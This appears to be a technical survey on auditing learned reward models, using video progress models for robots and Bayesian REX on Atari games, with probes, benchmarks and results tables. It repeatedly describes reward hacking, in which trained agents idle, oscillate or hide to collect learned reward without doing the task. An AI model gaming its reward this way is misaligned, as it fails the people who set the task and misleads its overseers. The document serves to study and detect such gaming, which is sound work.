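A tester can distinguish a progress model from a clock by altering an expert recording so that time and progress no longer advance together. The table uses a five-frame recording. The clock adds 0.2 for each frame it receives. The picture-based score depends only on what the frame shows and rises from 0.2 in frame 1 to 1.0 in frame 5.

| Replay | Frames in order | Clock | Picture-based score |
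|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 |
| Shuffled | 2, 5, 3, 1, 4 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.4, 1.0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.8 |
| Reversed | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 |
| Repeated section | 1, 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Held | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
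| Double speed | 1, 3, 5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 |

Ma and colleagues adopted shuffling. After the model scores the shuffled frames, they put the frames back in their original order and calculate VOC. In the table, the picture-based score still gets 1, while the clock gets 0. They also tell the model which frame came first, because many videos, such as one of a drawer opening, are equally plausible in reverse. With shuffling, VOC became low enough on failures to be useful. Treating a VOC below 0.5 as a failure was correct 71% of the time on simulated two-armed tasks, where the policy succeeded about half the time. Shuffling can't change the scores if a model scores each frame separately, so the test adds nothing in that case.

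Reversal is a harder test for models that receive a history of frames. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025) scores the reversed video separately, and the result should be close to the forward VOC after adjusting for the order. In *RoboBrain 2.5* (2026), the general-purpose model Gemini-3-Pro-Preview scored 98.42 out of 100 on forward videos, but no general-purpose model scored above 76.31 in reverse.

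In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) play a successful execution forwards and then backwards without a break. They average the correlation for the forward half with the correlation for the reverse half, where the scores should fall. A score that only tracks elapsed time gets 1 and −1, for an average of 0. TOPReward-32B had an ordinary VOC of 93.59 out of 100 but only 25.32 on this test. If its forward half scored about as well as usual, its reverse half must have averaged around −43, which means its scores tended to rise while the video showed the task being undone. The survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that most evaluated models follow elapsed time when it diverges from the state of the task.

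Replaying an expert video with duplicated frames shows whether a model rewards time in which nothing happens. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) altered expert videos by shuffling short chunks, duplicating frames, looping segments and adding backward drift. On one robot dataset, VIPER, the reward based on how probable a video is, fell by 6.0% when chunks were shuffled but rose by 7.0% when frames were duplicated. This fits the earlier finding that VIPER's video model sometimes gave high likelihoods to motionless trajectories. The paper's own reward fell by 16.8% and 21.1% under the same two changes. With only 16 expert episodes per dataset, the direction of these changes is more informative than their exact size.

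For the speed test, the tester can record an expert doing the task in ten seconds and again in twenty, then compare the scores at matching moments, such as the grasp and the release. A model that counts frames will give the slower recording about twice the score at each moment. *RynnValue* (2026) reports that models can exploit fixed intervals between frames and a frame's position in the sequence, and it counters this by varying the intervals and shuffling many of the training sequences. However, a model that receives the whole clip might score each frame by its relative position in the clip, which would give both recordings matching scores. The tester can catch this by cutting a recording off halfway, because the last frame would still score close to 1 even though the task is unfinished.

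Under the corridor's reward A, a slow expert that rests for one step in every cell on the way to the goal earns a total of 10.0, while a fast expert that walks straight there earns 5.5. Reward B, the change in position, gives both a total of 1.0.

Developers who train on altered videos should test on a different kind of alteration. For example, Robometer's training data includes rewound videos, so its score of 89.43 on the forwards-and-backwards test partly reflects training on similar videos. Testing it on paused or slowed videos would provide more independent evidence.

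### Why an expert pass is weak evidence

Even a useless reward can pass some versions of the expert test. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes the problem of degeneracy, in which the observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of rewards, the simplest of which is zero everywhere. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that no single experiment can rule out a constant reward, because an agent with nothing to gain could behave in any way, including like an expert.

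If the test only requires that nothing scores higher than the expert, a zero reward passes because every probe ties. The test should therefore also require the expert to score strictly higher than at least one bad probe, as in Ng's helicopter test. A reward can still pass by luck. If it ranks the expert and two bad probes at random, it puts the expert first one time in three. With nine bad probes, the chance falls to one in ten.

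Reward-learning methods often avoid degenerate rewards by choosing a reward that separates the expert from worse policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) maximises the reward gap between the expert and a poor policy, such as one that acts at random. If developers used random behaviour in this way, comparing the expert with a random agent mostly repeats the training, so an idle or oscillating agent is a better comparison.

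The reward model has often been trained on recordings of the expert, too. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that developers train robot reward models mainly on successful behaviour because failures are costly to collect and often filtered out. Testing on held-back expert recordings checks whether the model has memorised particular videos, but those recordings still resemble most of its training data. The agent will spend much of its early training doing things that no expert does.

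An expert also tends to combine good results with good style, so a high score doesn't show which one the reward measures. Suppose a helicopter reward depends only on how smoothly the aircraft moves. An expert pilot's landing would score well, but so would a smooth descent into a lake. To separate style from results, the tester can check whether a clumsy success, such as a bumpy but safe landing, scores higher than a polished failure, as it should. VOC doesn't help with this, and it can also miss unacceptable execution. Tian and colleagues point out that a robot can knock over a bowl while making steady progress in moving an object.

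### Experts better than the training data

An expert may also be much better than anyone in the training data. In Breakout, where the player clears a wall of bricks with a bouncing ball, recordings of beginners contain few screens with most of the bricks gone. A strong player reaches those screens regularly, so the learned reward has to extrapolate, scoring situations outside the range it was fitted to. The scores could keep rising, level off or fall. An audit of rewards learned from Atari play flagged a strong Breakout policy as risky.

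A low score for such an expert is a fault if the agent might become that good, because training would discourage further improvement. Liu and colleagues, who developed TimeRewarder, warn that models trained only on successful demonstrations may underrate unfamiliar-looking success and overrate failure. A high score is encouraging, but strong players also survive longer, so the tester should compare clips of equal length.

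In some progress models, the score stops at 1 when the task is complete, so an excellent performance and an adequate one end with the same score. This matters if the designers care about speed or careful handling, in which case they need to compare experts who differ in those respects.

Developers with a wide range of recordings can measure extrapolation directly. They train a version of the reward on the weaker half, then use it to score the stronger half, whose correct order they already know. If this version misorders recordings only slightly better than the best one in its training set, they have little reason to trust the final reward on play better than the best recording it was trained on. When the reward averages several networks, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, developers can also compare the networks' separate outputs. If these are similar on ordinary play but differ on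 expert play, the networks are probably extrapolating in different ways, and their average could change considerably if the developers trained them again.

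## An audit of rewards learned from Atari play

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020), Brown, Coleman and colleagues used idle, oscillating and skilled behaviour to check rewards learned for five Atari games. Only the idle agent followed a script. The oscillating behaviour came from a trained policy that had learned to oscillate, and the rest came from other trained policies and from one of the researchers playing by hand. Atari games keep a score, which can be used to check whether the learned rewards rank these behaviours correctly.

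### From 12 ranked games to thousands of rewards

The method, Bayesian REX, extends T-REX, which learns a single reward from ranked demonstrations. Many rewards can explain the same ranking, so Bayesian REX draws a large sample of them. The researchers took 12 games played by agents at various stages of training and ranked them by score, which gives 66 pairs. They hid the score and the number of remaining lives from the reward model.

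They first trained a network to summarise four successive frames as 64 numbers, called features. It learned partly from the ranking and partly from tasks that need no labels, such as reconstructing the frames or estimating how many steps separate two moments. They then froze the network. Each candidate reward is a list of 64 weights, $w$, and the return of a game is

$$G_w = \sum_t w^\top \phi(s_t) = w^\top \Phi$$

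where $\phi(s_t)$ holds the features at step $t$ and $\Phi$ is their sum over the game. Changing the weights does not change $\Phi$, so the network has to process each game only once.

To sample rewards, the program repeatedly makes a small random change to the weights and checks how well the new weights fit the 66 preferences under the Bradley-Terry formula. It always keeps a change that improves the fit and sometimes keeps one that worsens it, so weights that fit well appear often in the sample. Generating 100,000 rewards took about five minutes on a laptop, while an older Bayesian method, which has to train an agent for each candidate, took more than ten hours to generate one.

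The researchers then calculated each behaviour's return under every sampled reward and reported the mean and the 5th percentile, the value that 95% of the returns exceed. A high mean with a very low 5th percentile shows that the behaviour's return varies widely across the sampled rewards. The researchers proposed this pattern as a possible warning sign of reward hacking.

### Idling in Beam Rider and Breakout

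The audit began with four policies, A to D, saved at successive stages of training on the true score. In Beam Rider, a shooting game, both the mean and the percentile ranked them correctly. But the better policies also survived longer, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the learned rewards might just give a small reward for every step. An agent that takes no action can test this because, after the player is hit, no more enemies appear until the player moves.

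The idle agent lasted 99,994 steps, until the emulator timed out, and scored nothing. Its mean return was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for policy D, which scored 2,587 points in 2,965 steps. The idle agent's 5th percentile was −1557.1, far below policy A's 7.9, so the percentile flagged the problem. Per step, the idle agent's 5th percentile was −0.016 and its mean was +0.001, so a small disagreement at each step added up to a large negative return over the episode.

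In Breakout, an idle agent never releases the ball, so it never loses. The table shows results before and after a repair. The "trained" policy learned from the most probable sampled reward.

| Policy | True score | Mean before | 5th percentile before | Mean after | 5th percentile after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B | 15.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| C | 27.7 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 18.3 | 12.1 |
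| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| Trained | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

Before the repair, the percentile put the idle agent above policy A and put by far the best player last. The best demonstration scored only 32 points and never reached the upper layers of bricks. The researchers suggest this caused the second error, because the ranking could not rule out a reward for hitting only the lower layers.

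The idle agent's percentile might have been even higher if its Breakout run had lasted longer than 7,000 steps. If nothing on the screen changes, each sampled reward gives the same amount at every step, so a run of 99,994 steps would have raised the percentile from 1.0 to about 14, well above policy D's 6.2.

### Repairing the reward with ranked probes

To repair the Breakout reward, Brown and colleagues added one game by the trained policy, ranked above the original 12, and one idle game, ranked below them. They then sampled the weights again. The idle agent fell to last place, the trained policy rose to first, and policies A to D stayed in order.

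This repair takes little effort, because anyone who watches the two games can rank them. But both behaviours are now training data, so a retest needs new probes, such as an agent that releases the ball once and then stops moving. The researchers did not report training a new policy on the repaired reward.

The same repair worked in Seaquest, a submarine game in which the alarm had failed completely. Before the repair, the idle agent had a mean of 2471.6 and a percentile of 842.5, while policy D had 55.8 and 25.3. Adding one 3,000-step stretch of idling, ranked last, lowered the idle agent's figures to −321.7 and −578.2. The repair also slightly changed the order of the other policies. Policy B now had a mean of 3.7 and policy D 3.2, although D's true score was about 7% higher.

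### What episode length explains

Dividing each mean by the number of steps shows how much of an idle agent's return comes from surviving longer. The next table gives the results for all five games, using the figures from before any repair.

| Game | Idle steps | Idle mean | D mean | Idle mean per 1,000 steps | D mean per 1,000 steps | Idle 5th percentile | A 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
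| Beam Rider | 99,994 | 102.5 | 57.6 | 1.0 | 19.4 | −1557.1 | 7.9 |
| Breakout | 7,000 | 41.2 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 13.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Seaquest | 99,994 | 2471.6 | 55.8 | 24.7 | 24.6 | 842.5 | 10.8 |
| Enduro | 3,322 | 245.9 | 526.2 | 74.0 | 135.3 | −31.7 | 48.2 |
| Space Invaders | 504 | 18.8 | 150.5 | 37.3 | 177.4 | 3.8 | 20.6 |

In Beam Rider and Breakout, the idle agent's high mean comes entirely from its long survival. It receives less reward per step than policy D, so it would probably have ranked below D in runs of equal length. In Seaquest, runs of equal length would have produced a tie. Policy A receives 22.5 per 1,000 steps there, so the learned reward is close to a constant amount for each step survived.

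Seaquest also shows why the percentile can fail. The percentile measures disagreement among the sampled rewards, and here nearly all of them were wrong in the same way. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds depend on good features, accurate preferences and sampling that explores the possible weights properly.

In Enduro, a racing game, the idle agent lasts as long as policy A but gets a lower mean. In Space Invaders, enemy fire soon kills the idle agent, but the agent also earns less than half as much per step as policy A. The mean gave the right order in both games, so the alarm wasn't needed. The mean was wrong in three games, and the percentile put the idle agent last in only one of them, Beam Rider.

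The rewards were still useful for training even though they failed the idle probe. Agents trained on them scored around 5,500 to 5,900 in Beam Rider and 390 in Breakout, compared with 1,332 and 32 for the best demonstrations. One likely reason is that playing earned more reward per step than idling. In Beam Rider, with a discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward at the idle agent's rate gives a discounted return of about 0.1, compared with about 1.9 at policy D's rate. In Seaquest, where playing didn't have this advantage, the trained agents scored 606 and 735, only a little above the best demonstration's 600.

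### Probes played by hand

One of the researchers played four games of Beam Rider, each 1,000 steps long, to see whether the learned rewards could distinguish skill from activity. The good game scored 1,092 points, with a mean return of 12.4, and the bad game scored 396, with a mean return of 10.7. In the "adversarial" game, the player moved and fired but tried to miss, and scored 176 points with a return of 8.4. In the "pessimal" game, the player did not fire and steered into enemy bullets, and scored 0 points with a return of 6.6. The percentiles, from 5.8 down to 0.8, follow the same order.

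Because the games were equally long, survival can't explain this result, but the margins are narrow. The adversarial game scored a sixth of the good game's points yet earned two-thirds of its return. At that rate, it would overtake the good game if it lasted about 50% longer.

The four Enduro games were also the same length, 3,325 steps each. In the "periodic" game, the player overtook cars and then slowed down to let them pass, which makes it a hand-played oscillating probe.

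| Enduro behaviour | True score | Mean return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 177 | 246.7 | −113.2 |
| Periodic | 44 | 230.0 | −130.4 |
| Neutral: stays beside the last car | 0 | 190.8 | −160.6 |
| Ramming | 0 | 148.4 | −214.3 |

The order is right, but the periodic player earned 93% of the good player's return with a quarter of the points. Even the good game has a negative percentile, so a tester can't treat every negative value as a sign of a problem.

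The good human player's mean of 246.7 is almost the same as the idle agent's 245.9 and well below the 424.5 of policy C, which scored fewer points than the human. If the same sampled rewards produced the human and agent results, those rewards undervalued human play relative to play by trained agents, which supplied all the demonstrations.

Space Invaders had the widest range of hand-played behaviours. Brown and colleagues scored the whole games and then only the first 600 steps.

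| Space Invaders behaviour | True score, whole game | Steps | Mean, whole game | Mean, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plays well | 515 | 1,225 | 198.3 | 47.8 |
| Hides without shooting | 0 | 938 | 83.0 | 32.4 |
| Fires but tries to miss | 0 | 867 | 66.0 | 30.0 |
| Shoots only two columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Shoots its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 47.0 | 33.0 |
| Flees without shooting | 0 | 722 | 45.1 | 31.3 |
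| Fires without dodging | 210 | 638 | 44.3 | 40.9 |
| Seeks enemy bullets | 0 | 266 | 0.5 | – |

Hiding earned more than shooting two columns of aliens over whole games, but the three players who shot at aliens properly earned the most over the first 600 steps. The 600-step comparison shows that the reward does favour useful shooting. It doesn't show that the reward is suitable for training, where an agent that hides can keep collecting reward until it dies.

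The survival reward in Space Invaders isn't constant either. The hiding player earned 54 per 1,000 steps before step 600 and about 150 afterwards, so subtracting a fixed amount from every step would leave part of the problem. One possible cause is the aliens' advance, which continues whatever the player does. The researchers' visualisation showed that the features tended to follow the enemy ships' movement.

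### The agent that pressed left and right

An earlier version of Bayesian REX, trained without the full set of label-free tasks, produced a Beam Rider agent that repeatedly pressed left and then right. This kept its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes, where it could survive for a very long time. Brown and colleagues used the final version to score the first 2,000 steps of play by this agent and two others.

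| Beam Rider policy | True score | Mean return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true score | 2,135.2 | 36.7 | 19.5 |
| Trained on the learned reward | 649.4 | 68.1 | 38.1 |
| Left and right | 2.2 | 28.8 | 10.2 |

The oscillating agent came last, as it should, but it earned 78% of the return of the agent trained on the true score. Cutting the runs to equal lengths removed its main advantage, so it could well have earned the highest return over whole games.

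The learned reward ranks the other two policies in the wrong order. The better player earned less of it, so the reward is at fault by Ng's optimization verification test. The agent trained on the learned reward still achieved high scores over whole games, apparently by surviving longer. The two agents trained on learned rewards lasted about 9,500 and 11,000 steps, compared with 2,965 for policy D, but scored fewer points per step.

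### How reliable the percentile is

The percentile handled Breakout correctly in an earlier version of the work, *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019), which used features learned only from the ranking. The idle agent ran for 99,994 steps and had a mean of 6256.2 but a percentile of −134.9, far below policy A's −1.7. Two strong policies trained on learned rewards had percentiles of 25.2 and 75.7, so the percentile did not flag good play as a hack. The 2020 version changed the features, the scaling of the weights and the sampling, and the percentile then failed on both kinds of behaviour. An alarm that depends on these choices needs retesting on known behaviours whenever they change.

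The 2019 percentile also misranked policies in Beam Rider and Enduro. In Beam Rider, an agent trained on the average of the sampled rewards scored 879 points and policy D scored 2,619, but the agent's percentile was 61.2 and D's was 9.6. In Enduro, the policy with the highest score had the lowest percentile. Brown and Niekum suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings, so the 2020 version added the label-free tasks.

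The 2020 paper also tried two other ways to measure uncertainty. One was an ensemble of five separately trained T-REX networks. It gave the idle agent the lowest mean in all five games, apparently because it penalised long games and the idle agent survived longest. In Breakout and Seaquest, it also ranked policy A above the three better policies. An agent trained on the ensemble's reward in Seaquest scored zero.

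The other method used dropout to produce 50 variants of one network. It missed the idle agent in three games, most clearly in Seaquest, where the percentile value was 10478.5 for idling and 214.2 for policy D.

### What later work changed

In the Atari study, the researchers had to think of idling before they could rank it. Brown (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes a way to choose automatically which questions to ask a person. The program looks for states in which the agent's current policy could do much worse than the best policy under plausible rewards, and asks the person what to do there. In small grid tasks, this reduced errors faster than random questions did. But it requires finding the best policy for every sampled reward, which Bayesian REX was designed to avoid.

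Brown's dissertation also accounts for uncertainty during training, as well as in the audit. One chapter presents *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, a method that trains a policy to balance its expected return against its risk under the sampled rewards. Other researchers have since proposed similar ideas, several for training language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where an ensemble disagrees or human ratings vary. One baseline in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) gives a network several outputs and uses the lowest during training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises answers whose features differ from those of the answers the model gave before reinforcement learning.

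Taking uncertainty into account does not automatically make training more cautious. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that one standard Bayesian calculation replaces an uncertain reward $r$ with

$$\tilde r = \beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{r/\beta}\right] \ge \mathbb{E}[r]$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. With $\beta = 1$, a reward that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 counts as about 0.43, although its average is zero. Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, whereas a 5th percentile lowers it.

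Methods based on disagreement would miss the fault in Seaquest, where the sampled rewards agreed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures unfamiliarity instead. It trains a small network to predict another network's features on familiar data, and treats a large prediction error on a new answer as a reason for caution. On Atari, this signal might flag the idle Seaquest agent, because the demonstrations contain no long stretches of idling, but it might also flag the strong Breakout player, whose games look just as unfamiliar.

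## Behaviour that looks like success in robot tasks

In Beam Rider, a player who fired but tried to miss still earned two-thirds of a good player's return. The player's behaviour is an example of a near-miss probe, which resembles the task but fails it. A learned reward can rank the idle, oscillating and expert probes correctly and still score a near miss as high as the expert.

Suppose a robot has to put a red cup on a shelf. The learned reward gives 0.3 for grasping a cup of any colour, 0.3 for lifting it and 0.4 for releasing it on the shelf. The expert earns 1, and a robot that stands still or waves its arm earns 0. A robot that shelves a blue cup also earns 1, and only this probe shows that the reward ignores colour. An agent trained on such a reward may learn the wrong version of the task, like the robot that opened the wrong drawer more often after training on Robometer's scores.

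### Four contrast suites

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* introduces RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark designed around near misses. It has 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Trained policies controlled the robots, so these are recorded executions with natural failures, not scripted probes. The benchmark has four groups of videos, called contrast suites:

- **Motion without effect.** The robot wipes with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
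- **A broken constraint.** The robot grasps, carries and releases an object successfully, but chooses the wrong object or destination, or skips a step that should have come first.
- **An achieved condition later lost.** The robot completes part of the task and then undoes it.
- **A missing decisive view.** The camera doesn't show whether the robot succeeded, although another camera usually does.

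Annotators divided each task into units, such as one book on a shelf, and marked when the robot completed or undid each unit. A program used these marks to score the state of the task over time. In one video, the robot sweeps a shelf and its book off the table after 19.6 seconds, and the state score drops to 0. A second score, which counts completed actions, ends at 0.25.

The benchmark tests 27 evaluators, including learned rewards and general-purpose vision-language models. For each second in which the state score changes, it checks whether the evaluator's score moves in the same direction. Only 1,702 of the 17,381 changes are falls, so the results for falls are more informative than the overall accuracy. They combine precision $P$, the share of predicted falls that really happened, with recall $R$, the share of real falls that the evaluator predicted:

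$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The table gives $F_1$ for falls in each suite, with one camera view as input. An evaluator that always predicted a fall would get about 0.18 over the whole benchmark. The last column shows how many of 34 failed runs from the first two suites received a final score at least as high as the median for completed runs of the same task.

| Evaluator | Motion without effect | Broken constraint | Condition later lost | Missing view | Failed runs scored like successes |
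|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.274 | 0.185 | 0.317 | 0.208 | 3% |
| Robometer | 0.144 | 0.147 | 0.262 | 0.205 | 9% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.232 | 0.229 | 0.335 | 0.205 | 50% |
| TOPReward | 0.206 | 0.122 | 0.237 | 0.169 | 56% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.352 | 0.114 | 0.438 | 0.291 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.333 | 0.112 | 0.419 | 0.243 | 12% |

The first four are robot reward models, and the last two are general-purpose models that received each video as a sequence of frames. The general-purpose models detect falls best in three suites but worst when the robot breaks a constraint. In one video, a robot releases a product into the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full progress. Recognising this error requires checking the destination against the instruction, whereas a dropped object already looks like a setback.

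Most evaluators did poorly on broken constraints. An evaluator that always predicts a rise beat 19 of 26 evaluators on this suite by average $F_1$ for rises and falls, even though it never detects a fall.

Some of these comparisons use few examples. Only 54 falls follow a wrong placement, and the 66 falls that follow the loss of an achieved condition come from seven runs. Robometer predicted 55% of those 66 and VLAC-Cut 15%, but a different set of runs could easily change the gap.

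### Scores for whole runs and for single steps

Evaluators were better at comparing finished runs than at following changes within a run. On tasks whose runs differed in completion, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete run 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The 10% of runs with Robometer's highest final scores were all full successes, whereas a random selection would have contained 47% successes.

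The researchers looked at 131 runs in which the robot lost progress or never finished, and measured how strongly scores within each run correlated with elapsed time and with the state of the task. For 17 of the 27 evaluators, the correlation with elapsed time was stronger in most of these runs. For Robometer, it was stronger in 75% of them. The median difference between the two correlations was no more than 0.05 for any evaluator, so the gap was usually small.

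These results help a tester decide what to measure. A model whose final scores rank runs correctly may be good enough to select recordings for a dataset. Training an agent on the same model's step-by-step scores is riskier, because the agent can learn to raise the score without making progress.

The missing-view suite tests something slightly different, because the robot may have succeeded off camera. A poor view lowered the average $F_1$ of 24 of the 26 evaluators, compared with a clear view of the same run. None could report that the view was insufficient. When the researchers showed the general-purpose models two successive frames from videos with no view of the task, six of the seven predicted progress at least 55% of the time. This was partly because the question allowed only "closer" or "further" as answers. When shown whole sequences, these models kept their scores nearly constant,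 which seems sensible, but the benchmark counted it as an error.

Using more cameras can improve results. On runs recorded by three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's average $F_1$ in the two-frame test rose from 0.635 with the main view alone to 0.727 with all three views. A tester should therefore score the probes with the same cameras that training will use.

### Scripting a near miss

Each suite suggests a probe that a tester can script and compare with a similar run.

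| Suite | Near-miss probe | Comparison run | The reward fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion without effect | Wipe with the cloth two centimetres above the stain | Wipe with the cloth touching the stain | The raised wipe earns as much |
| Broken constraint | Put the product in the left basket when the instruction names the right one | Put it in the right basket | The wrong basket earns as much |
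| Condition later lost | Put a book on the shelf, then pull it off | Put the book on the shelf and leave it there | Pulling it off costs nothing |
| Missing view | Hold the arm between the camera and an unfinished task | Leave the unfinished task in view | Hiding the task earns more |

For the first two, a controller needs only one change, such as the height of the cloth or the position of the basket. The start, speed and length can stay the same, so any difference in reward comes from that change. A tester can also vary the height of the cloth gradually to find the height at which the movement no longer receives the reward for a wipe.

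When a robot meets a success condition and then undoes it, the total reward also depends on timing. Suppose the learned reward gives 1 for every step while the book is on the shelf and 0 otherwise. Over 100 steps, a robot that puts the book there at step 10 and removes it at step 90 earns 80, while one that leaves it there earns 90. The model scores every frame correctly, but undoing the task reduces the total reward by only a ninth. Rewarding the change in score instead would give the first robot a total of 0 and the second a total of 1. The tester should report the drop in score as well as the total.

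If a model takes instructions as input, the tester can create a near miss with even less work by changing the instruction and keeping the recording. For example, a video of an expert shelving a red cup shows a failure if the instruction is to shelve the blue one. In RoboValue, Liu and colleagues wrote four false versions of each instruction, changing the object, the action, the placement or another constraint. A model passed if its score rose more under the original instruction than under any of the four false ones.

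Random guessing would pass about 20% of the tests. Flora passed 69.5%, GPT-6.1 Sol 46.7% and Robometer 29.3%. The newer 8-billion-parameter Robo-Dopamine, which had a demonstration of each task for comparison, passed 1.2%. For each type of change, it gave the true and false instructions equal gains more than half the time, so it seems to have relied on the demonstration and largely ignored the instruction. Under the correct instruction, it still ranked the successful run above the unsuccessful one in 86.4% of pairs.

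### Comparing total reward with human rankings

Tian and colleagues tested whether total reward agrees with human judgements of real robot runs. They used data from RoboArena, where evaluators at several sites run different policies on the same task, without knowing which policy is which, and score each run from 0 to 100. Tian and colleagues added up the learned reward for each run and calculated how often the totals put a pair of runs in the same order as the human scores. They left out pairs with equal human scores, so random guessing would get 0.5.

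The tests covered three reward models. ReWiND learned from successful runs and artificially altered versions of them, GVL used GPT-5 to estimate progress, and Robo-Dopamine was a vision-language model fine-tuned to predict rewards. The tasks fell into seven categories: picking and placing, pushing and pulling, opening and closing, stacking, reorienting, pouring, and using tools.

Agreement was between 0.72 and 0.77 for picking and placing, where failures tend to be obvious. It fell to the low to mid 0.6s for reorienting objects and pouring. For tool use, it was between 0.52 and 0.62, so the weakest model was barely better than chance.

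Some of the disagreement may come from adding up the scores. A successful run that ends early can have a lower total than a slow failure, as happened with reward A in the corridor. But the frame-by-frame scores also contained errors. In a test on the researchers' own robot, the instruction was to lift a lid with two hands and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. All three models gave high rewards even though the lid hit the bowl. In another recording, a robot spilled nuts outside the plate while pouring them, and the scores from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

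The lid task would make a good scripted probe. The tester could move the lid along the same path twice, with the bowl a few centimetres closer the second time. Both runs would end with the lid on the table, so a reward based only on where the lid ends up would give them similar scores.

Liang and colleagues compared final scores instead of totals when they tested Robometer's ranking of failed, suboptimal and successful runs. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is closely related to the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. Robometer's correlation was 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The two versions of RoboReward, which grades runs from 1 to 5, had correlations of 0.50 and 0.47.

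The middle category is useful because it includes runs that almost succeed. In one example, a robot carries a marker towards a pen holder and drops it. Robometer's score rises during the approach and falls sharply after the drop, while RoboReward's stays high. Comparing only full successes with obvious failures would reveal little about this difference.

### When a correction fails

A robot that notices a mistake may try to correct it and fail. Liu and colleagues tested this case in RoboValue with recordings of a robot that human operators controlled remotely. After similar initial failures, the robot either continued without correcting the mistake, corrected it, or tried to correct it and failed. The operators chose these behaviours in advance, so the recordings are much closer to scripted probes than those in RRM-Bench-1K.

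The test checks whether scores rise or fall during each stage. For evenly spaced scores $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the trend is

$$D = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(v_j-v_i)}{\sum_{i<j}|v_j-v_i|}$$

The scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.5 give −0.2/0.4 = −0.5, which is a downward trend. To pass, a model's scores should fall during the initial failure. If the robot then ignores the mistake, they should not rise. If it tries to correct the mistake, they should rise during the attempt, then keep rising if it succeeds or fall if it fails.

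The highest result was 38.8%, from the newer Robo-Dopamine with a demonstration. Without demonstrations, RoboFAC, a model trained to assess robot failures, led with 33.8%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 32.5% and Robometer with 24.8%. If each trend were decided by a coin toss, a model would pass about 17% of the time. None of the results is much better than the roughly 33% that a model would get if its scores always fell, since it would pass whenever the robot ignored the mistake and never otherwise.

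Several models, including Flora and the newer Robo-Dopamine, were better at raising their scores during a correction than at lowering them after it failed. An agent trained on such scores could be rewarded for failed corrections.

The requirement that scores rise during an attempt is debatable, though. A model whose score rose only once the result was visible would fail the test, but its reward might still be safe to use. A simpler probe avoids this problem by comparing the score just before the attempt with the score after its result is visible. The score should rise if the correction succeeded but not if it failed.

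### Training on failures and altered videos

Many reward models learn mostly from successful runs, so adding failures is an obvious fix. Tian and colleagues tried this without retraining GVL, by adding examples of failures to its prompt. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos improved agreement with people by about 8% on simple tasks such as picking and placing, but did not help with tool use. Adding a reward for each step of the failed runs improved agreement by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring.

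The researchers obtained those step rewards by having GVL score each pair of runs ten times and keeping a set of scores whose totals matched the human preference. They then used the scores for the worse run as an example. The examples came from the tasks in the evaluation, so the gains might be smaller on new tasks.

Liang and colleagues also measured how much each of two training changes contributed to the rise in Robometer's ranking correlation from 0.31 to 0.64. Training it to compare runs, without any failed ones, raised the correlation to 0.54, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. The average difference between the final scores of successes and failures grew from 0.08 to 0.24 with comparisons, and to 0.32 when failed runs were added. In a simulated experiment, adding 1,929 failures to 1,709 successes raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.92.

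Many of the comparisons had no failed runs to draw on, so they used rewound videos or mismatched instructions instead. These substitutes are easy to make and can be useful, but a reversed success looks different from a real failure. For example, a cup that slips from a gripper falls under gravity, and a reversed video of someone lifting a cup doesn't reproduce that motion. Robometer did well when RoboValue played videos forwards and backwards, but it passed only about a quarter of the recovery tests.

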